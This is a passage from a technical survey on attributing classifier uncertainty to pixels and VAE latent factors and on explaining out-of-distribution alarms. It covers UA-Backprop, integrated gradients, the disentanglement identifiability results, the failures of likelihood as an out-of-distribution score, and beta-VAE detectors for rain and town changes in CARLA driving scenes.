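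The latent search added little to these explanations. Passing the image through the autoencoder without the search gave average accuracies of 35% and 31%, about the same as with it, and took a small fraction of the time. The autoencoder tends to redraw strange images as familiar ones. This distorts a CLUE for a classifier's uncertainty, but it was useful here because reconstruction error is part of the score being explained.

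Fine-tuning the language model on a few thousand images paired with correct explanations raised its average accuracy to at least 98%, even without counterfactuals. The training examples covered the same six causes as the test, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle other causes.

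## Assigning a classifier's uncertainty to the factors of a variational autoencoder

CLUE needs a generative model and a separate search for every image. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduced UA-Backprop, which needs neither. It starts from an ensemble's uncertainty about an image and works backwards through the networks, dividing the uncertainty at each stage until every pixel has a share. The output is still a heat map, but the uncertainty can also be divided among the latent factors of a VAE, such as rain or stroke width, so the explanation can name a property of the image.

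### How UA-Backprop divides uncertainty among pixels

UA-Backprop has three steps:

1. Divide the uncertainty among the classes. Entropy is a sum with one term per class, so each class's share of the total uncertainty is its own term, $-\bar p_i \log \bar p_i$, where $\bar p_i$ is the ensemble's average probability for class $i$. Averaging the same term over the separate networks gives the class's aleatoric share, and the difference between the two is its epistemic share.
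2. Pass each class's share to the logits of each network. The probability of a class depends on every logit, so part of its share goes to its own logit and part to the others. The gradients of the softmax function set the proportions, which add up to 1.
3. Pass each logit's share to the pixels. An existing gradient method maps how strongly each pixel affects the logit. Wang and colleagues rescale this map so that its values add up to 1, multiply it by the logit's share, and average the results over the networks.

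The two models from earlier, which predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), have 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Each class contributes 0.5 bits to the total uncertainty and 0.2345 bits to the aleatoric part, so its epistemic share is 0.2655 bits. The proportions in the second step depend on a temperature setting. For the first model at a temperature of 0.5, 60% of the first class's share goes to the first logit, and 97% of the second class's share goes to the second logit. The two logits receive 0.166 and 0.365 bits, which still add up to 0.531.

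The pixel shares add up to the whole uncertainty, so the method satisfies completeness. But each stage only distributes a total in fixed proportions, so the shares would still add up if the pixel maps in the third step were random. Completeness therefore doesn't show that the uncertainty has been assigned to the right pixels.

No pixel can have a negative share, either. Wang and colleagues chose this because they want the map to show imperfections in the image, and they assume that imperfections only add uncertainty. The path integral of Perez and colleagues allows negative shares, so it can also show which parts of an image make its class clearer.

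### Blurring tests and pasted patches

Wang and colleagues tested UA-Backprop by blurring the pixels with the largest shares of epistemic uncertainty and recording the largest fall in that uncertainty. They used highly uncertain images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives the median fall when they blurred up to 5% of the pixels and an average that also includes the results for 2%.

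| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Average, 2% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 85% | 85% | 30% | 76% | 61% |
| Blur IG | 52% | 97% | 32% | 90% | 58% |
| FullGrad | 87% | 77% | 27% | 71% | 57% |
| δ-CLUE | 90% | 58% | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| CLUE | 87% | 63% | 15% | 35% | 39% |

FullGrad is the gradient method that UA-Backprop uses in its third step, applied here directly to the uncertainty. Blur IG adds up gradients along progressively sharper copies of the image, which probably helps it in a test based on blurring. UA-Backprop had the best average because it never did badly, though it came first in only one of the eight comparisons, CIFAR-100 at 2%. CLUE and δ-CLUE did well on digits and poorly on photographs, where a VAE has more trouble producing a convincing image with lower uncertainty.

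Scores from different blurring tests are hard to compare. CLUE's score for MNIST is 87% here but was 29% in the test by Perez and colleagues. Wang and colleagues limited the number of pixels rather than the amount of information they blurred away, and they measured only epistemic uncertainty.

UA-Backprop did much worse in a 2024 follow-up by Wang, Biswas and Ji, *Optimization-based Uncertainty Attribution Via Learning Informative Perturbations*, which shares two authors with the original paper. In images with high total uncertainty, blurring the pixels that UA-Backprop chose removed 21% of the uncertainty on average, compared with 53% for a simple method that covers up one part of the image at a time and 74% for the new method. Some of the drop from 61% to 21% may come from the switch to total uncertainty, because blurring tends to raise the aleatoric part. The test also suits the new method,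 which learns which regions to highlight by blurring them and checking whether the uncertainty falls.

Another test in the same paper is more informative because it introduced a known cause of uncertainty. It replaced a square patch of each test image with a patch from a training image and kept the images whose uncertainty rose most. A method succeeded if a box around the most highlighted area overlapped well with the patch. UA-Backprop succeeded on 18% of CIFAR-10 images, 25% of CIFAR-100 images and 26% of SVHN images, compared with 70%, 75% and 83% for the new method. On larger photographs, UA-Backprop did slightly better, succeeding on 70% compared with 64% for the new method.

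*No single metric tells the whole story* (2026) compared combinations of uncertainty estimates and attribution methods on eight measures. Agreement between the methods was low. Methods that alter the image had mostly done better at finding the patches, but gradient-based methods were more consistent. The best choice of method therefore depends a good deal on which measure one trusts.

### From regions to semantic factors

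Finding the pasted patch is a fair goal for a heat map, because the patch has a location. But if a digit has unusually thick strokes, an accurate heat map would colour most of the digit, and a reader couldn't tell from it whether the digit was unusual for its thick strokes, a slant or an odd shape.

In 2024, Hanjing Wang, Shiqiang Wang and Qiang Ji, who had also worked on UA-Backprop, proposed semantic uncertainty attribution to fill this gap. They use a VAE to disentangle semantic factors in its latent space, then link the classifier's uncertainty to those factors. The method can also explain OOD detection. High uncertainty identifies an input as OOD, and the factors linked to that uncertainty indicate why. For the thick digit, a successful explanation would point to stroke width.

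Like CLUE, the approach has nothing to explain when the classifier is confident about a novel image. It also needs a latent space in which each dimension has an interpretable meaning, and obtaining one is most of the difficulty.

### Integrated gradients through the decoder

Researchers could link uncertainty to latent factors in several ways, for example with integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced this technique to divide a network's prediction among its input features. The example is not meant to describe the 2024 method.

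Integrated gradients add up the gradients of the uncertainty along a path from a baseline to the image, which includes points where the uncertainty is still rising. The gradient at the image alone shows how fast the uncertainty changes with each factor, but it can't rank the factors when the uncertainty is at its maximum. With two classes, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the probability $p$ of the first class is $\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 0 when $p = 0.5$, so the gradient is zero for every factor.

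Let $D(z)$ be the image that the decoder produces from the code $z$, and let $F(z) = U(D(z))$ be the classifier's uncertainty about that image. Let $z^*$ be the code of the image to explain and $z'$ the code of a baseline. The share of latent dimension $j$ is

$$A_j = (z^*_j - z'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\big(z' + \alpha(z^* - z')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

To compute $A_j$, one decodes equally spaced codes on the straight line from $z'$ to $z^*$, as Perez and colleagues do, and finds the gradient of the uncertainty at each code. $A_j$ is the average gradient for dimension $j$ multiplied by the change in that dimension from $z'$ to $z^*$. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 passes are enough for integrated gradients on ordinary inputs.

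As $\alpha$ increases, $F$ changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all dimensions, of the distance moved times the gradient. Integrating that rate gives the total change, so the shares add up to $F(z^*) - F(z')$. The uncertainty about the real image $x$ then has three parts:

$$U(x) = \underbrace{F(z')}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{\sum_j A_j}_{\text{latent factors}} + \underbrace{U(x) - F(z^*)}_{\text{reconstruction}} .$$

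Suppose the classifier's uncertainty is 0.94 for an image of a digit, 0.90 for the VAE's reconstruction of it and 0.05 for the baseline. The factors' contributions must then add up to 0.85, the difference between the reconstruction and the baseline. Stroke width might contribute 0.60, slant 0.30 and size −0.05, where the minus sign means that the digit's size makes it slightly easier to classify. The remaining 0.09 consists of the baseline's 0.05 and the 0.04 difference between the image and its reconstruction. For an OOD image that the VAE reconstructs badly, this difference may be the largest part of the uncertainty, and it isn't assigned to any latent factor.

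The baseline must be chosen with care. For explaining an object recogniser's predictions, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, because the scores for it are close to zero. Featurespace, the company behind the method of Perez and colleagues, points out that this reasoning doesn't apply to uncertainty, since a classifier is often very uncertain about a black image. The centre of the latent space can also be a poor baseline. In the toy space of cats and dogs, the entropy there is 1 bit, the maximum. The centre of the cat cluster is a better baseline, with an entropy of about 0.004 bits.

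### The same uncertainty on rotated axes

Even with a perfect decoder and a good baseline, the shares depend on the axes of the latent space. In a two-dimensional example, $z_1$ encodes rain and $z_2$ encodes brightness. The classifier's uncertainty is $U = z_1^2$, so it rises with rain and does not depend on brightness. The baseline is (0, 0) and the image to explain is (2, 0).

On the straight path between them, $z_1 = 2\alpha$, and the gradient with respect to $z_1$ is $2z_1 = 4\alpha$. Its average along the path is 2, and $z_1$ moves by 2, so rain gets a share of 4. Brightness gets 0, so the explanation correctly attributes all of the uncertainty to rain.

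Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates of any image are

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt2},$$

and the uncertainty in terms of them is

$$U = \frac{(u-v)^2}{2} = \frac{u^2}{2} - uv + \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

The image at (2, 0) is now at about (1.41, −1.41). The same calculation gives $u$ and $v$ a share of 2 each. The image, the classifier and the uncertainty are unchanged, but the explanation now has two equal causes instead of one. Neither factor has a simple name, because increasing $u$ adds rain and brightness, while increasing $v$ adds brightness and removes rain.

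Other angles give other answers. After a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the shares are $4\cos^2\theta$ and $4\sin^2\theta$:

| Rotation | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | 0 |
| 30° | 3 | 1 |
| 45° | 2 | 2 |
| 60° | 1 | 3 |
| 90° | 0 | 4 |

Every row adds up to 4, so completeness cannot determine which one to choose, and neither can the other conditions that justify integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that it is the only attribution method that meets certain sets of conditions, but their results take the coordinates as given. One of the conditions is that stretching or shifting a single coordinate does not change the shares. The shares are therefore the same whether a dimension measures rain in millimetres or inches, but they can change if the dimension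 mixes rain with brightness.

The rotation also adds the product $-uv$, which contributes 2 of the 4 units and belongs to neither coordinate alone. The straight path splits these 2 units equally between $u$ and $v$. A path that changes $u$ first and then $v$ gives 1 of the 4 units to $u$ and 3 to $v$. On the original axes, every path gives all 4 units to rain. Such products also occur outside this example. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) found that second-order effects, which include squares of single features and products of two, dominate predictive uncertainty.

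The direction in which a classifier's uncertainty rises may not match any concept people have a word for, so picking the axes that give the simplest explanation, with all 4 units on one coordinate, may not give an interpretable one. If the uncertainty had been $u^2$, this rule would have produced a single cause made of equal parts rain and brightness.

### Why unlabelled images cannot fix the axes

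The VAE's prior does not settle the matter. A standard normal prior in two dimensions has the density

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotation leaves that distance unchanged, since $u^2 + v^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$. If a second decoder first rotates its code back and then applies the original decoder, it produces exactly the same images with exactly the same probabilities. No number of unlabelled images can show which of the two decoders has the right axes.

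In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a general version of this result for any prior that has a density and two or more independent latent variables. For every such prior, there are infinitely many ways to re-encode the variables so that the new ones have the same distribution as the old, but each new variable depends on all the old ones.

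Each re-encoding gives a second generative model that produces the same distribution of images as the first, so a method that learns only from images cannot distinguish the two. A representation that separates the factors of one model mixes the factors of the other. The method may happen to separate the factors that people care about, but no one can confirm this from the images alone.

The proof extends the rotation to priors that are not rotationally symmetric. Suppose rain and brightness are independent and each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A plain rotation would turn the square of possible values into a diamond, so the change in distribution would reveal the rotation. The proof instead converts each variable to a standard normal variable, rotates, and converts back. For an image with rain at 0.9 and brightness at 0.5, the first conversion gives (1.28, 0), a rotation by 45 degrees gives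 (0.91, −0.91), and converting back gives about (0.82, 0.18). Over all images, the new coordinates are again independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, but changing only the rain changes both of them.

The theorem leaves disentanglement possible in practice, but shows that success depends on inductive biases, the assumptions built into a model about which solutions to prefer, and on whether those assumptions fit the data. An ordinary VAE already has one such bias, because its encoder gives each dimension its own variance but cannot express correlations between dimensions. If a code has a variance of 0.01 along $z_1$ and 1 along $z_2$, then after a rotation by 45 degrees it has a variance of 0.505 along both axes and a strong correlation between them. The encoder cannot represent this correlation, so training may favour the original axes. However, those axes may not correspond to rain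 and brightness.

Locatello and colleagues also measured how reliable these biases are by training more than 12,000 models with six VAE-based methods, including the beta-VAE, on seven sets of simple images with known factors. The method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and the method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%. The other 41% came from the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and other random choices in training. Two VAEs that differ only in their seeds could therefore lead to different explanations of the same classifier's alarm.

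The researchers also could not find a dependable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and other quantities computable from unlabelled images did not track disentanglement consistently. Settings that worked on one dataset, when judged by the same measure of disentanglement on another, did at least as well as a random choice in only 59% of trials. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures do not always agree on which representations are disentangled.

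Penalising dependence between dimensions mostly worked for codes sampled from the encoder's distribution. For most of the methods, however, the means of those distributions became more correlated as the penalty grew stronger. An explanation normally starts from the mean, so a stronger penalty could make its factors harder to separate.

### Labels, pairs and built-in assumptions

Extra information can rule out the unwanted rotations, and labels are the most direct kind. If some of the training images are labeled with how hard it was raining, the model can be trained so that a chosen dimension matches those labels, which also gives the dimension its name.

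Paired images need less work. Suppose two images differ only in rain and have the codes (0, 0) and (2, 0) on the correct axes. On axes rotated by $\theta$, the first coordinate changes by $2\cos\theta$ and the second by $-2\sin\theta$. If only one coordinate is allowed to change, $\theta$ must be a multiple of 90 degrees. These rotations can swap the two coordinates or reverse their signs, but they can't mix them. A person still has to find out which coordinate represents rain.

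With more dimensions, pairs that differ only in rain fix only the rain axis, and the other axes can still rotate among themselves. If the baseline is fixed, this rotation does not change the share of uncertainty attributed to rain, so a user who only wants to know that share does not need a fully disentangled latent space. The division of the remaining uncertainty among the other axes is still arbitrary.

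Built-in assumptions can also make it possible to identify the factors. If the factors combine linearly and do not follow bell curves, the classical technique of independent component analysis can recover them from unlabelled data. Images require nonlinear combinations, for which there is no such general guarantee. Locatello and colleagues suggest using other structure, such as the order of frames in a video or the effects of an agent's own actions. Successive frames may show the same street while the rain changes, which makes them similar to a pair of images that differ only in the rain.

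All of these remedies require knowing in advance which factors matter, or having data in which those factors vary separately. This is a serious restriction for complex data. In *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder*, Rahiminasab (2022) considers it impossible to fully disentangle scenes from the driving simulator CARLA through weak supervision, such as grouped images, because many of the scenes' generative factors are unknown or abstract. Rahiminasab therefore aims for partial disentanglement, using only the observed factors and leaving the others mixed.

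## Rain or an unfamiliar town: finding the unfamiliar factor in driving images

Partial disentanglement may be enough for a system that needs to recognise only a few causes of an alarm. Rahiminasab gives the example of a car whose driving network has learned only from dry city streets. Rain and country roads are both out-of-distribution for this network, but they call for different responses, so the system can't choose between them unless the alarm indicates the cause. If nobody has analysed the hazards of country roads well enough, the system should hand control to a human driver. In rain, switching to a more cautious network that allows for reduced grip may be safer than suddenly handing control to a driver who isn't paying attention.

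In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) trained DAVE-II, a steering network designed at NVIDIA, on camera images from two scenes in the driving simulator CARLA. In a test scene with heavier rain than any in the training data, the network's steering errors sent the car into a side wall. A system that identified rain as the problem could have switched to a controller that relies on radar or lidar instead of the camera.

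Both studies look for the cause in the latent variables of a VAE. A common alternative is to measure how badly the VAE reconstructs an image, but Ramakrishna and colleagues point out that this is less robust for unusual images at the boundary of the training distribution. Rahiminasab rejects another alternative, using the VAE to estimate the likelihood of the whole image, because OOD images can have higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

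### Why likelihood fails as an out-of-distribution score

A generative model learns a probability density over images, and an image's likelihood is the density the model assigns to it. One would expect unfamiliar images to have low likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this with Glow, a model that maps each image reversibly to a latent code and can compute the image's likelihood exactly. They trained Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested it on the house numbers of SVHN.

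The house numbers were more likely than the CIFAR-10 test images. SVHN averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. VAEs and PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, showed the same reversal. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not correct it. Images of one flat colour were the most likely of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

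Nalisnick and colleagues trace the reversal to the spread of the pixel values. The two datasets have similar average values, but SVHN varies less around them, so its images lie nearer the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. Making images greyer, which reduces their variation, raised their likelihood. The reversal did not occur when a model was trained on SVHN's house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

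Even a perfect model can make this mistake. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the model has learned this curve exactly, and the OOD data have mean 0 and variance 0.25. With natural logarithms, the average log-likelihood is −1.419 for the training data and −1.044 for the OOD data. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain such cases with a formula that Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. For training data $P$, OOD data $Q$ and a model $p_\theta$,

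$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

A detector needs the left side to be positive. In the example, the first KL term is 0.318, the second is 0 because the model is perfect, and the entropy of $Q$ is 0.693 lower than that of $P$. The total is −0.375 because the OOD data's lower entropy outweighs their difference from the training data.

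Researchers were still trying to solve the problem in 2026. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five kinds of correction, including one that flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones, and criticizes them all for relying on one or a few summary numbers. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) found that two such corrections kept some of likelihood's biases. Their method uses a newer kind of model that maps images reversibly to random noise. A familiar image should become a list of numbers that look like independent draws from a standard bell curve, while an unfamiliar image may leave a pattern in the noise. Testing for such patterns worked better than likelihood or either correction.

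Kim and Yoon's own remedy adds noise to each image before computing its likelihood, adding more when a separate, pretrained network scores the image as less similar to the training data. This put the likelihoods in the right order. It worked about as well when the generative model received only the noise, without the image. In that version, the likelihood depends on the image only through the pretrained network's similarity score, so an explanation of the alarm would have to start with that score.

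Density can work better on a network's internal representations than on pixels. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) fitted a density model to the representations of a standard classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the density model's average AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.93, close to the best existing detectors. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it was only between 0.52 and 0.71. They also prove that density is the best possible score if OOD inputs are spread evenly through the space, but real OOD inputs may not be.

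Li and colleagues found that a better density model can be a worse detector. When they deliberately worsened the fit of a model of ImageNet representations, its OOD detection steadily improved. Moving from pixels to latent variables therefore does not guarantee a reliable alarm, but it does give a separate number for each latent dimension, and a dimension may correspond to something a person can name.

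### Choosing a latent space by mutual information gap

Ramakrishna and colleagues ran a beta-VAE alongside the steering network. They took its training data from eight CARLA scenes of 750 images each, with rain and brightness between 0% and 50% on the simulator's scales, and set aside 2,000 of the 6,000 images for calibration. Three scenes formed a rain group, with precipitation of 5%, 40% and 50%, and three formed a brightness group, with brightness of 9%, 25% and 40%.

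The researchers had to choose the number of latent dimensions and the weight $\beta$, which both affect how well the factors separate. They compared settings by the mutual information gap, a measure of disentanglement that Ricky Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018. The mutual information $I(L; f)$ between a latent dimension $L$ and a factor $f$ is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. For a set of factors $F$, the gap is

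$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\frac{I(L_1; f) - I(L_2; f)}{H(f)},$$

where $L_1$ is the dimension that carries the most information about $f$ and $L_2$ is the runner-up. Dividing by the entropy of the factor puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose rain and brightness each have two equally common levels, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. If the most informative dimension for rain carries 0.8 bits about it and the next carries 0.1, the gap for rain is 0.7. If the figures for brightness are 0.5 and 0.4, its gap is 0.1, and the average gap is 0.4. A low gap can mean that two dimensions share the information about a factor or that no dimension carries much of it.

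Testing each setting requires training a new network, so Ramakrishna and colleagues used Bayesian optimization to limit how many they tried. After some random trials, this method fits a statistical model that predicts the gap for untried settings, then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement. They compared it with a random search and a grid search of all 360 combinations.

| Search | Dimensions | $\beta$ | Best gap | Time |
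|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 30 | 1.4 | 0.0018 | 14 hours |
| Grid | 30 | 1.4 | 0.0017 | 182 hours |
| Random | 40 | 1.5 | 0.00032 | 20 hours |

Bayesian optimization saved time, but even the best latent space found had a gap of only 0.0018. By this measure, the best dimension for each factor carried hardly more information about it than the runner-up. The method therefore depends heavily on the next step, which matches dimensions to factors.

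### Matching dimensions to rain and brightness

Ramakrishna and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each latent dimension's encoding and the standard normal distribution, then averaged its frame-to-frame change over each scene. They counted a dimension as sensitive to rain if this average differed a lot between scenes with light and heavy rain.

Dimension 2 had the highest sensitivity in the rain group, at 0.09, and became the rain dimension. Dimension 25 had the highest in the brightness group, at 0.16, and became the brightness dimension. Each dimension also responded to the other factor, though less strongly. Dimension 25 came second for rain, at 0.06, and dimension 2 scored 0.07 for brightness.

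The general OOD detector used the four most sensitive dimensions from each group, five in all after removing duplicates. In an ordinary VAE with $\beta = 1$ and 30 dimensions, using only five selected dimensions raised the F1-score, a combined measure of missed and false alarms, from 85.9% to 95.8%. Raising $\beta$ to 1.4 increased the five-dimension score only to 97.0%, but it increased the lower of the detector's sensitivities to the two factors from 63% to 96%. Tuning for disentanglement therefore improved coverage of both factors more than it improved overall detection. However, each of these figures comes from a single choice of network, and the random seed alone can change how well a VAE separates factors.

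### From a latent dimension to an alarm

While the car is driving, the system calculates a novelty score for each camera image by averaging the KL divergences of the selected dimensions. For the rain alarm, the only dimension is number 2. The score then goes through four steps:

1. Compare the score with those of the 2,000 calibration images. The p-value is the fraction of them that score at least as high. If 20 do, it is 0.01.
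2. Combine the p-values of the latest 20 images, $p_1, \dots, p_{20}$, into one number, $M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{20} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon$. This number, called a martingale, becomes large when low p-values keep occurring.
3. Add the logarithm of $M$ to a running total and subtract a constant, which is 14 for the general detector. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
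4. Raise the alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, which is 100 for the general detector.

If all 20 p-values are 0.5, the natural logarithm of $M$ is about −2, so the running total stays at zero. If they are all 0.01, the logarithm is about 39.5 and each new image adds 25.5 to the total, which passes 100 after four images. A single odd image has little effect, which prevents some false alarms but makes the system slower to react.

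In the tests, the general alarm came an average of 12.6 frames after the change, or about one second at 13 frames a second. The simulated car was moving at half a metre per second, so it travelled about half a metre before the alarm. A car at 50 km/h would travel more than 13 metres in the same time, although Ramakrishna and colleagues say the number of images in the window should depend on the speed. Computation took 74 milliseconds per image on one processor core, just within the 77 milliseconds between frames.

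### Results in the simulator

The researchers tested the system on one familiar scene and on four scenes that became unfamiliar after two seconds. In the sequences they plotted, the alarms indicated the right cause each time.

| Change in the scene | General alarm | Rain alarm | Brightness alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Rain rises from 40% to 60% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brightness rises from 25% to 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
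| Rain and brightness both rise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New stretch of road | Yes | No | No |

The new road is the most interesting case because the system had no dimension for it. The general alarm sounded but the rain and brightness alarms did not, so a user could conclude that something else had changed. However, Ramakrishna and colleagues report a precision of only 46% for this scene over 20 runs. They calculate precision with the formula most researchers use for recall, but whether the figure is read as precision or recall, more than half of the cases it counts were errors. Their comparison systems, which used a separate classifier for each factor, did much worse, at roughly 1%, because they wrongly attributed the change to rain or brightness.

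Separate classifiers also need more memory as the number of factors grows. For the 38 labels of nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, the researchers estimate that separate VAEs would need 137 gigabytes, compared with 11 for a single VAE with a few dimensions per label. This estimate depends on one latent space keeping 38 factors apart, which seems doubtful because the gap for two was only 0.0018.

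The experiment did not test whether naming the cause leads to a better response, because the system switched to CARLA's built-in autopilot whenever the general alarm sounded, whatever the cause. The autopilot steers with hard-coded information from the simulator, so rain can't disrupt it, but a real car has no such fallback.

### A small test on real streets

Ramakrishna and colleagues also tried their method on nuImages, a set of 93,000 annotated photographs from real drives, this time with traffic and pedestrians as the factors. They trained on four scenes that contained both, and their search gave 30 dimensions and a $\beta$ of 1.1, with a mutual information gap of 0.0006. They assigned dimension 9 to traffic and dimension 22 to pedestrians.

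The unfamiliar sequence consisted of 70 images with almost no pedestrians. The general detector flagged 65 of them, missing the first five while its window filled up. The pedestrian dimension flagged all but the first nine. In a familiar sequence of 30 images, the general detector and the pedestrian dimension raised no false alarms, and the traffic dimension raised two.

These results are encouraging, but they cover a single unfamiliar sequence, about 35 seconds long at two images per second. The description of that sequence is also inconsistent, with traffic mostly within the training range in one place and mostly zero in another. If it was mostly zero, the traffic dimension should have raised an alarm but did not.

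Much of the difficulty was finding suitable data. The method needs sequences in which one factor changes while the others stay roughly the same, and real recordings rarely provide them. nuImages labels objects such as cars and pedestrians only coarsely, and a person had to choose the thresholds for grouping the images. Splitting the data left gaps in the sequences. Shadows, reflections, trees and sun glare also affected the latent variables, although the researchers did not want to explain these factors.

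### Assigning the dimensions before training

In the 2021 method, a dimension gets its name only after training, and a different set of images might lead to a different choice. Rahiminasab decides before training that dimension 3 of a 30-dimensional VAE will encode rain and dimension 6 will encode the city. Since unlabelled images alone can't determine the right axes, the training also uses information about which images differ in only one factor.

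This form of supervision is called match pairing. It requires groups of images that share a factor or differ in it, but no exact measurement for each image. Rahiminasab used images from two towns in CARLA, city three, which has country roads, and city four, which has highways. Each town appeared in low and moderate rain, giving four groups of 750 training images, or 3,000 in total:

| | Low rain | Moderate rain |
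|---|---|---|
| City three | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| City four | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Groups 1 and 2 differ only in rain, as do groups 3 and 4. Groups 1 and 3 differ only in the town, as do groups 2 and 4. For each such pair of groups, training applies two rules:

- The adaptation rule requires the dimension assigned to the changing factor to have different distributions for the two groups.
- The isolation rule requires all the other dimensions to have the same distribution for both.

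Both rules measure the difference between two encodings with the KL divergence. For bell curves with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$, this is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Suppose dimension 3 encodes a street in low rain with mean −1 and the same street in moderate rain with mean 1, both with variance 0.25. The divergence is 8, which satisfies the adaptation rule well. If dimension 6 has the same mean and variance for both images, its divergence is 0, as the isolation rule requires. If brightness had also varied within the rain pairs, for example because heavier rain always came with a darker sky, the rules could not have separated the two factors, and dimension 3 would probably encode both.

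Real scenes will rarely satisfy both rules completely. Rahiminasab therefore uses a logic tensor network, a method that turns logical rules into training losses and lets each rule be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The total loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\Big[\text{Rec} + \text{Reg} + \sum_{f \in \{\text{rain},\,\text{city}\}} (\text{Adapt}_f + \text{Iso}_f)\Big],$$

where Rec is the reconstruction error and Reg is the usual penalty for departing from the prior. Each further factor would add two more terms and would need its own pairs of groups. With three levels of each of five factors, there would already be 243 possible combinations, although training might not need all of them.

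### Testing each factor with clusters

The adaptation rule pushes low and moderate rain apart, so the familiar values of dimension 3 form two clusters instead of a single bell curve around zero. The earlier method's KL score would no longer make sense, because a typical image may lie far from zero. Rahiminasab instead uses 600 calibration images to find the two cluster centres with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and fits a mixture of two bell curves around them. An image is OOD with respect to rain if its value in dimension 3 has a low probability under the mixture. The test for the city does the same with dimension 6.

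If the clusters were centred on −1 and 1 with a spread of 0.2, an image at 0.9 would count as familiar rain. An image at 2.1 would trigger the rain alarm because it is 5.5 spreads from the nearest centre, and so would an image at 0, which is five spreads from both centres. The system might treat rain halfway between low and moderate as unfamiliar, even though a driving network that handles both could probably handle anything in between. The test images included no rain between these levels, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen.

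The unfamiliar conditions were heavy rain, no rain, and city five, which has urban roads. The AUROC was 0.98 for rain and 0.89 for the city. Rahiminasab also ran the earlier beta-VAE method on the same data, and it reached 0.7 for rain and only 0.25 for the city. An AUROC of 0.25 is worse than guessing, because the detector usually rated images of the unfamiliar city as more familiar than images of the known cities. Two other methods that learn from pairs of images scored about 0.5 for both factors.

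The number of test images casts some doubt on the 0.98 for rain. Rahiminasab drew 324 images from each of the four familiar groups and 162 from each of the eight other combinations of town and rain, and reports equal numbers of ID and OOD images. The numbers are equal, at 1,296 each, only if the 324 images of city five in low or moderate rain count as unfamiliar rain. If they do, part of the 0.98 comes from the rain dimension reacting to the town, which the isolation rule should prevent.

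### What the dimensions encoded

Mutual information shows more directly how well the two factors separated. The table shows the two dimensions that carried the most information about each factor.

| Factor | Method | Best dimension | Information | Runner-up | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Assigned dimensions | 3 | 0.36 | 21 | 0.01 |
| Rain | Earlier beta-VAE | 125 | 0.28 | 49 | 0.28 |
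| City | Assigned dimensions | 6 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.02 |
| City | Earlier beta-VAE | 49 | 0.16 | 125 | 0.15 |

With assigned dimensions, each factor had one dimension that clearly carried the most information about it. The earlier method spread each factor over dimensions 49 and 125, and its matching procedure chose dimension 125 for both. Even a correct alarm from that dimension therefore did not indicate whether the cause was rain or an unfamiliar town.

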